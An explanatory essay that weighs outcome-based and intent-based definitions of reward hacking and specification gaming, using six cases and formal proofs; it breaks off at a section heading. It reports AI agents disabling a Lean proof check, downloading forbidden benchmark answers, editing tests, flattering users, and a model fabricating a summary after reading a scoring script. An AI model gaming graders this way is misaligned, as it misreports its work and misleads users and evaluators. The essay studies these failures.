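# Can AI Exploits Be Defined by a Single Test?

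## What the dispute is about, and six cases to test it on

In artificial intelligence, an exploit is a solution that scores well in a way people consider illegitimate. A program learning a racing game may collect more points by driving in circles than by racing, and a language model asked to write working code may instead alter the tests the code must pass. Researchers usually call such behaviour reward hacking or specification gaming. But some of the field's most admired results also came from systems that found high-scoring solutions no person had thought of. People disagree about what separates an exploit from a clever solution, and about whether any single test could distinguish them.

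### Scores and what they stand in for

The problem starts with how AI systems learn. In reinforcement learning, designers put an agent into an environment, such as a game or a simulated house, and write a rule that turns its behaviour into a number, called the reward. The agent tries different actions, and training makes those that led to high reward more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that determines how the agent acts in each situation. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from researchers, gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. Large language models first learn from huge amounts of internet text, and developers then use reinforcement learning to improve them at tasks like mathematics and programming.

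The calculation uses only the reward number, not what the designer wanted. If the robot's reward depends on how little clutter is visible, pushing things under the table works as well as tidying them away.

Rewarding the real goal directly sometimes fails because the agent would never reach it. In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. A program can easily detect this, but it happens so rarely that an agent rewarded for nothing else would have nothing to learn from. Designers therefore tend to reward the game's score, which goes up when the player kills monsters, collects gold or gets further down. Dharna and colleagues recount that in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters over and over. In other tasks, nobody can write the goal down precisely.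 One of their examples is keeping a suitably polite tone in conversation.

The proxy reward is the number a program computes and optimizes. The true reward represents what the designer or user wants, and usually nobody has written it down. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) used both in the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance by the true reward.

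The same gap exists after training, whenever someone sets a finished model a task and scores the result. The grader is whatever does the scoring, which may be a set of tests, a program, another model or a person. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, gave models a batch of small tasks in which one task file was empty. They told the models that the grader would check only that every task had an answer in roughly the right format. In one run Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that the article it had to summarize was missing, read the scoring script, and made up a summary. The batch of tasks was one of eight settings, and every model they tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of them.

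### One word, several uses

In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Dharna and colleagues treat "reward hacking" as another name for the same thing. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes the two slightly, describing specification gaming as following the letter of an objective against its intent, while "reward hacking" emphasises exploiting the reward signal or the evaluation machinery. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some people use "reward hacking" only for what a model learns to do during training, while others use it for any exploitation of a grader, even after training has ended. "Exploit" is a plainer word that doesn't specify what makes the solution illegitimate.

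Researchers often get by without settling this. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says of reward hacking that "you kind of know it when you see it", but adds that the lack of a formal definition has held back work on preventing it. Recognising it on sight would be enough if everyone agreed on which cases count. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm turned the block upside down instead of stacking it. They place the flipped block on the same spectrum as Move 37, a celebrated move by a Go-playing program, and write that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them".

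An objective way might be a definition by necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary for being a square if nothing can be a square without meeting it, as with having four sides. A condition is sufficient if anything that meets it must be a square. A classical definition lists conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient, as when a square is defined as a flat, closed figure with four equal sides and four equal angles. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* uses squares to show how such definitions fail. "A four-sided, closed plane figure" is too broad because it includes every oblong. "A red four-sided regular figure" is too narrow because a square could be blue. This would be true even if no one had ever drawn a blue square, because the definition has to hold for every possible case.

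The same method works on exploits. If an exploit were any high-scoring solution the designers did not expect, a brilliant winning move that no expert foresaw would count as one. That is a strong reason to call the definition too broad.

However, a lot of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. One question is what researchers and others already mean by "exploit". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls an answer to this a descriptive definition, and a mismatch with existing usage counts against it.

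One can also ask which test would best serve some purpose, such as comparing models or deciding which behaviour to train away. Philosophers call this kind of definition an explication. It respects the central uses of a word and settles the rest by deciding what would be a "good thing to mean" for that purpose. People with different purposes might reasonably choose different tests. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, for instance, count an action as gaming if developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly. Those two conditions face the difficulty about brilliant moves if they are taken as an account of what everybody means by the word, but as a working rule they only have to sort the runs that occur in eight settings the researchers designed themselves.

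To decide a given case, an investigator needs the facts and a labelling rule, which is the written rule a study uses to decide which runs count as exploits. People can agree on a definition and still not know whether a particular run falls under it, because a file of correct answers looks the same whether an agent worked them out or copied them.

Proposals for defining an exploit fall into five main kinds. The first is based on outcome, so that an exploit is a solution that raises the score without serving the true goal. The second is based on intent, so that an exploit is a high-scoring solution that departs from what a designer, developer or user had in mind. Writers with a background in computer security tend to focus instead on how the agent got its score, and ask whether it crossed a boundary, for example by reading hidden answers or tampering with the grader. Others think it is a mistake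 to look for one test because the word covers two phenomena, flawed rewards in training and cheating on a task that someone has stated to the model. Finally, "exploit" may be a cluster concept, which applies when a solution meets enough of a set of criteria, none of which is necessary. A criterion here is any feature that counts towards calling a solution an exploit. A contested case is a solution that is an exploit by some plausible criteria but not by others.

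### The six cases

The first four cases in the table are particular events. The last two, the flattering answer and the edited test, are types of case, each covering many possible runs.

| Case | Task | What the system did | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boat (2016) | Play a boat-racing game, with the game's points as reward | Circled in a lagoon and hit the same three targets again and again | On average 20 percent above human players |
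| Move 37 (2016) | Win a game of Go | Played a stone where convention advised against it | Won the game |
| The disabled check | Prove a theorem so that a proof checker accepts it | Submitted an invalid proof together with a setting that switched off the check | 1.00 |
| The copied labels | Work out which billing records belong to the same customer, without looking up solutions online | Downloaded the hidden answers and put them into the required format | 1.00 |
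| The flattering answer (type) | Answer a user's question | Praised the user or agreed more than the facts warranted | A high rating from a model of user feedback |
| The edited test (type) | Write code that passes a set of tests | Changed the test file, but submitted a correct solution | All tests passed |

The field's stock example is still a decade-old case of an agent playing a boat-racing game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the company had included the game, CoastRunners, in an internal benchmark for racing games. Most people think the aim of CoastRunners is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress round it. OpenAI assumed that the points would still reflect racing, and gave the agent no other instruction to race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle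 and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored more than anyone could by completing the course normally. Krakovna and colleagues add that whether such a loophole is a problem depends on the purpose of the exercise. Finding one is a good sign if a researcher only wants to know how good a learning algorithm is at raising a given score.

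Move 37 comes from a March 2016 match in Seoul between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles. DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes how the company first showed the program thousands of expert games and then had it play thousands more against versions of itself. In the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a way of pressing on an opposing stone from diagonally above, on the fifth line from the edge. Go players learn to do this only on the third or fourth line. David Silver, who was there with the DeepMind team, later recalled that players thought the operator had made a mistake. Dharna and colleagues reprint his recollection beside a new one from Marc Lanctot, who was watching in the company's London office. Lanctot recalls that the colleague narrating the game there stopped abruptly, and the room spent the next hour or two trying to guess the plan. In a statement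 that History of Information reprints, DeepMind put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game and took the match 4–1. Lee said he had thought of the machine as mere probability calculation, but the move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Professionals have since studied AlphaGo's ideas, and human play has improved. The move was unforeseen and went against centuries of teaching, but AlphaGo won under the ordinary rules of Go, and DeepMind wanted it to win.

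The disabled check and the copied labels both come from version 3 of Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark for agents that work at a computer's command line. Its first release had 74 tasks, and the benchmark is now on version 4. As a precaution, the benchmark's makers collect an agent's finished files and grade them in a separate container that the agent can't reach. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for monitoring benchmark runs, describes how two agents got full marks anyway.

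One agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a small trusted core, the kernel, checks proofs. The agent submitted a purported proof that the kernel would have rejected, along with a setting that turned off the kernel's check. The grader rebuilt the whole project from the submitted source, as its designers intended, so the setting took effect and disabled the check the grade depended on.

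The other agent had to group a telecom company's messy records by customer. Terminal-Bench allows internet access but instructs agents not to look online for solutions or hints specific to the task. The agent found the public repository behind the task, downloaded the answer files and converted them, and ten tests passed. In a different run on the same task, an agent built a matching procedure from the records it had been given and received the same reward. No one can tell the honest run from the copied one by comparing the final file with the right answers.

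The flattering answer involves no tampering. Developers often train a language model against a preference model, a second model trained to predict which answers people like. If people tend to like praise and agreement, the preference model rewards both, and the language model learns to flatter, which researchers call sycophancy. Both *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an essay on how people use the term, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues include sycophancy among their examples. Yet the model has broken no rule, the user may well be pleased, and somebody chose to measure user approval.

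Published reports of test tampering mostly concern agents that failed at the real work. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists agents that overwrite tests, delete the lines that would report an error, or end the program early, and in each instance they pass without a correct solution. The edited-test case is much harder to judge because the agent's code is correct and would have passed the original tests. The user has the code they asked for, but their test file has been changed. The agent may have edited the test to force a pass it turned out not to need, or to fix a mistake in the test. Zheng and colleagues report that benchmarks differ on similar cases, including whether a failed attempt at an exploit counts and whether an honest solution counts when it follows an abandoned exploit.

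Four of the six cases seem clear at first. The boat, the disabled check and the copied labels look like exploits, and Move 37 does not. If a proposed test contradicts one of these impressions, its proponents need a good explanation of why the impression was mistaken. The flattering answer and the edited test do not seem clear, so proponents also need to give a reason to accept the proposed test's verdict on them.

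## Exploits as divergence between the score and the true goal

Under the outcome-based proposal, an exploit is a solution that scores well but serves the true goal poorly. This definition easily distinguishes the boat from Move 37. The boat collected points without racing, whereas Move 37 helped AlphaGo win, which was both what the score measured and the true goal.

The proposal also doesn't require anyone to guess what the designers expected or whether the agent understood that it was doing something wrong, so it applies even to a program that had only learned to steer in circles. Because it compares two quantities, researchers can state it mathematically and prove things about it. A designer might then find out before training whether a reward is safe to optimize.

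### Hackable pairs

Skalse and colleagues asked whether there is any way in which improving a policy by the proxy reward could make it worse by the true reward. Write $J_1(p)$ for the total reward that policy $p$ earns on average under one reward function, and $J_2(p)$ for its total under another. The two reward functions are a hackable pair if there are available policies $p$ and $q$ such that

$$J_1(p) < J_1(q) \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(p) > J_2(q).$$

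Let $J_1$ be the proxy reward and $J_2$ the true reward. The pair is hackable if moving from some policy $p$ to another policy $q$ raises $J_1$ but lowers $J_2$, and unhackable if no two policies are reversed in this way. Ties don't count as reversals, so an unhackable proxy can give two policies the same score even when one has a higher true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. It earns a fixed reward for each room it cleans. The true reward is 1 per room, written [1,1,1]. One proxy gives no reward for the kitchen, [1,1,0], and another rewards only the attic, [1,0,0]. The last row of the table adds a policy that acts at random.

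| What the robot cleans | True reward [1,1,1] | Proxy [1,1,0] | Proxy [1,0,0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Whole house | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 |
| Whole house with probability 0.4, otherwise nothing | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |

The proxy [1,0,0] gives cleaning only the attic a score of 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen a score of 0. The true reward gives them 1 and 2, which reverses their order, so this proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair. The proxy [1,1,0] scores the two policies equally. It also never reverses the true reward's ranking of any two of the robot's eight possible choices of rooms, so it and the true reward are an unhackable pair as long as the robot always makes the same choice.

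Whether a proxy is hackable is easy to misjudge by eye. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a designer can safely score each room as 1. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because the attic and bedroom together score higher than the kitchen alone (2 against 1) but are worth less (2.5 against 3).

If the robot may act at random, the supposedly safe proxy [1,1,0] and the true reward form a hackable pair. The first and last rows of the table show that the attic-only policy has a higher proxy score than the other policy, 1 against 0.8, but a lower true value, 1 against 1.2.

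Skalse and colleagues proved that this is nearly always so. Their theorem concerns the set of all stochastic policies, which choose actions with certain probabilities. If two reward functions are unhackable on this set, and neither gives every policy the same total, they must rank all policies in exactly the same order. The proof is simplest for agents that can toss a coin at the start and act on the result throughout:

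1. Suppose the pair is unhackable. Take the policies with the highest proxy reward, and from these pick the one with the highest true reward. If some other policy had a higher true reward still, its proxy reward would have to be lower, and the two would be in reverse order. So one policy is best by both rewards. By the same reasoning, one policy is worst by both.
2. Let the agent follow the best policy with some probability and the worst policy otherwise. As that probability goes from 0 to 1, both rewards climb steadily from their lowest values to their highest.
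3. Any policy $p$ therefore earns the same proxy reward as one of these mixtures, and the same true reward as one of them.
4. If those are different mixtures, pick a mixture that lies between them. By one reward $p$ beats it, and by the other $p$ loses to it, which contradicts the assumption in step 1. So they must be the same mixture, and both rewards put every policy at the same point on a single scale.

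With the proxy [1,1,0], the robot's best policy is to clean the whole house and its worst is to do nothing. Cleaning the attic earns half the highest possible proxy reward but only a third of the highest true reward. The last row of the table shows a reversal because the probability of 0.4 lies between a third and a half.

Many agents can't toss a coin once and remember the result, because their policies depend only on the current state. In a hallway, choosing a direction at random and sticking to it is very different from choosing again at every step. The theorem still holds for these agents, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives an intuitive reason. If a very small change to an agent's action probabilities raises one reward and lowers the other, the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair. If no such change exists anywhere, the two rewards always rise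 and fall together, so they rank all policies alike. This argument works for any set of policies that leaves room for small changes in every direction. The theorem therefore holds even for only the policies that come close to the highest proxy reward, or only those that are nearly deterministic, since both sets leave enough room.

A finite list of policies escapes because there are gaps between its members. Suppose the robot has its eight fixed choices, and the proxy's reward for the kitchen is slowly lowered from 1. The proxy ranks cleaning the bedroom and kitchen above cleaning the attic until the kitchen's reward reaches 0, when they tie. Below 0, their order reverses. A designer who stops at 0 has a proxy that no longer distinguishes these two choices but doesn't reverse the order of any pair. Skalse and colleagues proved that such a proxy exists for any finite set of policies that differ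 in behaviour. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition that rules out a degenerate case but doesn't change the broader conclusion.) But language models normally pick each word at random from a probability distribution, and training adjusts those probabilities by small amounts, so the finite case offers them little protection.

Almost every real proxy therefore forms a hackable pair with the true goal. That is a useful warning, but hackability is a property of two reward functions, not of an agent's behavior. The points in CoastRunners and the goal of racing were a hackable pair before any agent had played the game. They would still have been one if the agent had learned to race properly, so hackability can't distinguish circling in the lagoon from finishing the course.

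Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking" and call their own definition arguably too strict. It also counts reversals that nobody need worry about. A robot learning to wash dishes might in principle find a policy that solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty. That policy would have a low proxy reward and a high true reward, so its existence makes the pair of rewards hackable, though training would never find it. They suggest ignoring reversals that make little difference to the true reward, or weighting each reversal by how likely training is to encounter it.

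*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* sets a minimum size for reversals in a related problem, where an agent plans inside an inaccurate simulation of the world. A reversal counts only if the gap between the two policies exceeds some tolerance both in the simulation and in reality. This change makes it possible to prove that a simulation is safe, provided the agent doesn't plan too far ahead. The safe planning distance gets shorter as the simulation gets less accurate.

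### Doing worse than the base policy

To judge a solution, one has to decide what to compare it with. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue that a definition of reward hacking must distinguish reasonable proxies from rewards that never had anything to do with the goal. An agent trained on the true reward with its sign reversed would do terribly, but nobody would say that it had hacked a proxy. They say the definition must also specify how bad the result has to be. A language model that produces high-scoring nonsense has plainly hacked its reward, but one that produces mediocre answers may not have.

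*A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* meets both requirements by comparing the optimized policy with a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour. This may be the behaviour a designer had in mind when writing the reward, or the behaviour that supplied the data for a learned reward.

A reward function is a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation, $r$, with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. The main example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is a short total commute. In normal driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so average speed is a sensible proxy.

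Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimized for a correlated proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

$$J(\text{optimized}, \text{true reward}) < J(\text{base}, \text{true reward}).$$

In the simulator, the self-driving cars learned to block the highway on-ramps. Traffic already on the highway flowed freely and average speed rose, but drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Commutes became far longer than under ordinary driving, so the behavior meets the definition of hacking.

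Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments. One simulates Covid-19 lockdown policy, with a proxy that leaves out the political damage from decisions. Another simulates patients with type 1 diabetes, with a proxy that prioritizes the cost of insulin. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler that makes all of them look watered. Another environment trains a language model on a small reward model and uses a larger one as the true reward. The table gives each policy's median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, even for negative numbers.

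| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Best result when kept close to the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
| Blood glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

In all five environments, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and training on the proxy alone pushed the true reward well below the base policy's level. This is good evidence that the definition covers standard examples of reward hacking, but much weaker evidence that it excludes what it should. The researchers chose environments that people already regarded as examples of hacking, and the drops were so large that almost any threshold would have detected them. None of the five contains a surprising but legitimate solution, or a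 policy that cheats on some tasks and does well on the rest.

The last column comes from a method they call regularization, which penalizes a policy for straying from the base policy and needs nobody to label exploits. A theorem lies behind it. Let $P$ be the optimized policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, and $G$ its gain in true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Let $D$ be the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how differently the two policies behave. It is zero if they visit the same states and take the same actions equally often, and it grows quickly if the new policy spends much of its time where the base policy rarely goes. Then

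$$G \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(P - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,D}\right).$$

The proof splits the proxy into a part that moves with the true reward and a remainder that does not. Under the base policy, the remainder has a mean of zero and a variance of $1-r^2$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how far a change of policy can shift that mean, and this limit is the square root in the formula. If the proxy has risen by more than this limit, the excess must come from the true reward.

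For example, suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy reward has risen by one standard deviation. If $D$ is 1, the true reward must have risen by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If $D$ is 4, the formula gives (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

The divergence has to cover the situations an agent reaches as well as the actions it picks. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy takes almost the same action at any one moment, but the patient's glucose drifts far out of the healthy range.

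The guarantee covers only policies that never do anything the base policy never does. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that in some environments the right-hand side can't rise above zero, even though a better policy exists. And the penalty depends on how unfamiliar a behaviour is, regardless of whether it is good or bad. For instance, a penalty for straying from human play would have counted against AlphaGo's Move 37, because a human player was very unlikely to choose it. Yet the move was not a hack under the definition, because AlphaGo won. The penalty would therefore be a poor way to decide what counts as an exploit, although it is a cautious way to train.

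Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the definition but change the training. They consider every true reward that has the required correlation, $r$, with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This requires choosing a value for $r$, which nobody can calculate without observing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one that gave the best worst-case result, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. They point out that the earlier method chose its setting by looking at the true reward, which a designer couldn't do in practice. They also note that the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward in states the base policy never visits, so the reward there could be arbitrarily bad. One would often expect to find exploits in those states.

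### When a policy improves and cheats

The base-policy threshold works poorly when the same policy both improves and cheats. In a hypothetical example, a model attempts 100 programming tasks, and a careful outside check establishes how many it really solves. Before training, it solves 50 and passes the tests on the same 50, so the base policy has a true reward of 0.50. After training, it solves 60 and passes the tests on another 20 by hardcoding, or writing the expected outputs into the program instead of computing them.

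The trained model's score is 0.80 and its true reward is 0.60. Since 0.60 is higher than 0.50, this is not reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Yet the model passed a fifth of the tasks by what most programmers would call cheating.

This verdict is right for a designer who wants to know whether training did more harm than good, since the trained model is more useful than the old one. But people who ask about exploits often want to know about a particular solution, which an average over 100 tasks hides.

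Applying the threshold task by task can repair the test only for tasks the base policy sometimes solved. Suppose it solved one of the hardcoded tasks half the time. The true reward on that task falls from 0.5 to 0 under the hardcoded program while the score rises, so the repaired test catches the exploit. But if the base policy never solved the task, the true reward stays at 0 and the test misses the exploit. This is a serious gap, because an agent has most to gain from cheating on tasks it can't do.

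A looser test could require only that the score rises while the true reward does not. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a real case in which an automatic process was revising the instructions for a system that identified defects and explained its reasoning to an AI judge. One revision copied the judge's favourite vocabulary. The share of explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same, so a test that requires a fall would miss this exploit. Wahi concludes that a rising score with a falling true reward is a useful warning sign but can't be the whole definition, since an exploit may leave quality unchanged or be there from the start.

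Under the looser test, the hardcoded programs and the copied vocabulary are both exploits, but so are honest mistakes. A programmer may write a program that they believe is correct but that has a bug the tests don't cover. The score rises and the true reward does not, as with hardcoding. Someone who cares only about results may group the two together, but most people would not call an unnoticed bug an exploit.

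The choice of base policy causes a separate problem. Compared with a stronger model that solved 65 of the 100 tasks, the trained model would fall short and count as hacking, even though its code hadn't changed. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that the base policy is a free parameter. Doing worse than a very good policy needn't be harmful. They add that a single threshold doesn't measure severity, so a policy that falls just short of it is classified the same way as one that does enormous damage.

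They propose two fixed reference points instead. The baseline value is what the world would be worth if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value is what it would be worth if its state had nothing to do with human preferences, so that people lost the benefit of everything they had built. They measure a bad outcome by how far it falls from the baseline towards the orthogonal value. In their worked example, the baseline and orthogonal values are about 7.8 and 0, so a result of 3.9 is halfway to catastrophe, while a robot knocking over a vase leaves the result close to the baseline.

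This baseline suits a definition of catastrophe, but it makes a poor test for exploits. If nobody had deployed the programming model, it would have solved no tasks, so even a model that hardcoded most of its answers would be above the baseline as long as it did no other damage.

Sometimes no good base policy exists. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) address this case in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They use a mediocre policy only as a contrast, asking people to compare its runs with the optimized policy's, and they learn a correction to the proxy from the answers. A mediocre base policy would be a weak threshold for identifying exploits, because an optimized policy could cheat a great deal and still do better than it on the true goal.

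Reward hacking can be defined without a base policy. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines it as occurring when the proxy reward far exceeds the true reward for some state and action. Applied to the actions an agent takes, this definition would catch each hardcoded program, whatever the average. As written, though, it only requires that such an action exist, so, like hackability, it describes the rewards and not the agent. It also assumes that both rewards use the same scale, and Wahi warns that changing the proxy's units changes the gap between them.

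A harmful error in a proxy does not always lead to an exploit. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a proxy that gives a bad output a middling reward, too low to make it the best-scoring option. The agent can still get stuck near that output for a while during training, which slows its improvement. The proxy diverges from the true reward, but the agent never ends up with a high score for a bad output.

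### What supplies the true reward

All these definitions take the true reward as given. This is reasonable in a traffic simulator, because total commute time is easy to compute and few people would dispute it as a measure. It was less straightforward in the language-model experiment, where Laidlaw and colleagues treated the larger reward model as the truth but didn't train a policy on it directly because they had found that it, too, could be hacked. If the larger model's scores were the true reward by definition, a policy that scored highly would be good. Calling that hacking requires a further standard, which the formal setup does not contain.

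Wahi calls the true reward an idealization. Researchers approximate it with independent tests or expert review, and Wahi asks them to state what these measure instead of treating them as an oracle. Marklund and colleagues assume that designers could write down their own preferences if they had enough time. On that view, there is a fact about what the true reward is even when nobody has worked it out. But someone still has to work it out before anyone can use the definition to decide a case, and the hard cases are those where people would write down different preferences.

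They might disagree about whether the true reward should cover only the result or also the route the agent took to it. The mathematics allows either. Laidlaw and colleagues attach rewards to states and actions, so a true reward could subtract points for opening a file of hidden answers. Skalse and colleagues discuss tampering, in which an agent corrupts the process that produces its reward, for instance by interfering with a sensor. They note that a reward function could forbid all tampering as long as the state records its effects. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method, people compare whole runs, so they can mark a run down for how it reached its result.

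Whether copying the labels counts as an exploit depends on how the true reward is defined. If the true reward is 1 for any correct file and 0 otherwise, the copied file earns 1. This matches its score, so the run is not an exploit. If the true reward is 1 only when the agent worked out the answers itself, the copied file earns 0 while its score is still 1, so the run is an exploit.

Most people would prefer the second verdict, but whoever writes that true reward must first decide that copying is illegitimate, and the calculation only repeats that decision. The same method could classify Move 37 as an exploit. A traditionalist might believe that good Go means respecting the conventions about where to play a shoulder hit, and write a true reward that subtracts more for breaking them than it adds for winning. AlphaGo's win would then have a high score and a low true reward. Nearly everyone would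 say that the traditionalist had chosen the wrong true reward, but the definition provides no basis for that judgment.

The outcome test is most informative when people can see that a result is bad without defining cheating or knowing how the agent got its score, as with a diabetic patient's dangerous glucose levels or a line of cars stuck on a ramp. The disabled check is another example, since an invalid proof doesn't establish the theorem, whoever asked for it.

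A defender could try to include the copied labels in this group. The benchmark's makers wanted to find out whether the agent could sort the customer records. They didn't need the sorted records themselves, since they already had the answers, and they can't learn from a copied file whether the agent could do the sorting. Described this way, the result itself is bad, so a special rule about how the agent got it is unnecessary.

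This is a good reply on behalf of the benchmark's makers, but a telecom company that only wanted its records sorted would have been content with the same file. Whether the run succeeded therefore depends on whose goal is used. The flattering answer raises the same problem, because a user who enjoys the praise and a developer who wants accurate answers would define the true reward differently.

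## Exploits as departures from what someone intended

The traditionalist's scoring rule for Go seems irrelevant to AlphaGo because DeepMind built the program to win, not to respect conventions about shoulder hits. This suggests that whoever set the task should set the standard for judging a solution. An exploit would then be a high-scoring solution that departs from what that person intended.

The designers' intentions easily explain why people admire Move 37 but not the boat. DeepMind got the win it wanted, though in a strange way. OpenAI wanted the boat to race, but it went round in circles.

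It also explains how the same behaviour can be an exploit in one project and a discovery in another. In a standard simulation, a humanoid robot has to walk forward as fast as possible, and the trial ends if its torso drops too low. Dharna and colleagues describe a team that removed this cut-off to see what ways of moving would turn up. The robot fell over and learned to slide on its hips, its feet hardly touching the ground. Someone who needed a walking robot would call that an exploit, but this team was pleased because they wanted variety.

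Most informal definitions mention intention. Krakovna and colleagues' definition refers to "the intended outcome". Rogero's review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), describes reward hacking as an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly "but is not the intended behavior". *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, uses the term for pursuing the score "without doing the intended engineering work".

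The security technologist Bruce Schneier applies the word "hack" to any system of rules, including tax codes and sports. *The Coming AI Hackers* (Schneier, 2021) defines a hack as a "clever, unintended exploitation of a system" that subverts the system's rules or norms at the expense of some other part of the system. It also defines a hack as something a system allows but that is "unintended and unanticipated by its designers". *The Big Idea* (Schneier, 2023) changes that last phrase to "unanticipated and unwanted by its designers".

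### Three versions of the test

A solution is "unanticipated" if the designer did not foresee it, "unintended" if it conflicts with what the designer had in mind when writing the task, and "unwanted" if the designer would reject it on learning all the facts. Each condition suggests a different test for an exploit. In the table, "yes" means that the case counts as an exploit.

| Case | Did the designer fail to foresee it? | Does it conflict with what the designer had in mind? | Would the designer reject it, knowing all the facts? |
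|---|---|---|---|
| The boat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Move 37 | Yes | No | No |
| The disabled check | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The copied labels | No, the instructions ruled out looking up solutions | Yes | Yes |
| The flattering answer | No, developers now expect it | Unclear | A developer probably would, a user might not |
| The edited test | No, it is a familiar trick | Often the user had no view | Depends on why the agent made the edit |

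If a solution counts as an exploit whenever its designers failed to foresee it, then the better a system is at finding what they missed, the more of its successes are exploits. Move 37 would be one, and so would a celebrated result in physics. In 2014 Mario Krenn wrote a program that searched for arrangements of laboratory equipment that would entangle photons in complex ways. He assumed that the equipment he had allowed could produce at most nine dimensions of entanglement, but a week later the program had found a ten-dimensional state. Krenn told Dharna and colleagues that he spent days discussing it with his supervisor before he understood it. The program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that he had never heard of, and his team generalized it and published the idea.

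The test also leaves out any exploit that somebody expected. Terminal-Bench's makers told agents not to look for solutions online, presumably because they expected some to try, so the copied labels would not count. Counting them because nobody foresaw that particular download would make every solution an exploit, since nobody foresees the exact program an honest agent will write either. The boat has been famous since 2016, so a designer who rewarded points in a similar game today would expect circling, and the test would not count it as an exploit.

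It works better to ask whether a result departs from the designer's aim, rather than from the method the designer had in mind. DeepMind aimed to win at Go. Krenn aimed for complex entanglement, and his limit of nine dimensions was a mistaken belief about what was possible. Both surprises served the designers' aims, so neither is an exploit.

Designers never consider much of what matters about a task. Krakovna and colleagues write that the false assumptions built into tasks are often "details that simply never occurred to the designer". Dharna and colleagues give the example of researchers who trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The researchers hoped for inventive strategies and got several, but the seekers also learned to climb on a box and surf it to the hiders' shelter, which was possible only because of the way the simulator applied forces.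 The researchers had wanted the kind of creativity a human player might show, without exploitation of flaws in the physics, but they probably had no view on box surfing before they saw it.

This definition is no better than the test of foresight if "unintended" covers anything the designer never thought of. If it covers only solutions that conflict with an aim the designer had in mind, box surfing may well not count as an exploit, since the seekers were supposed to find the hiders and did. Editing a test raises the same problem, because a user who asks for working code has probably never considered whether the agent may correct a faulty test.

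### What a fully informed designer would accept

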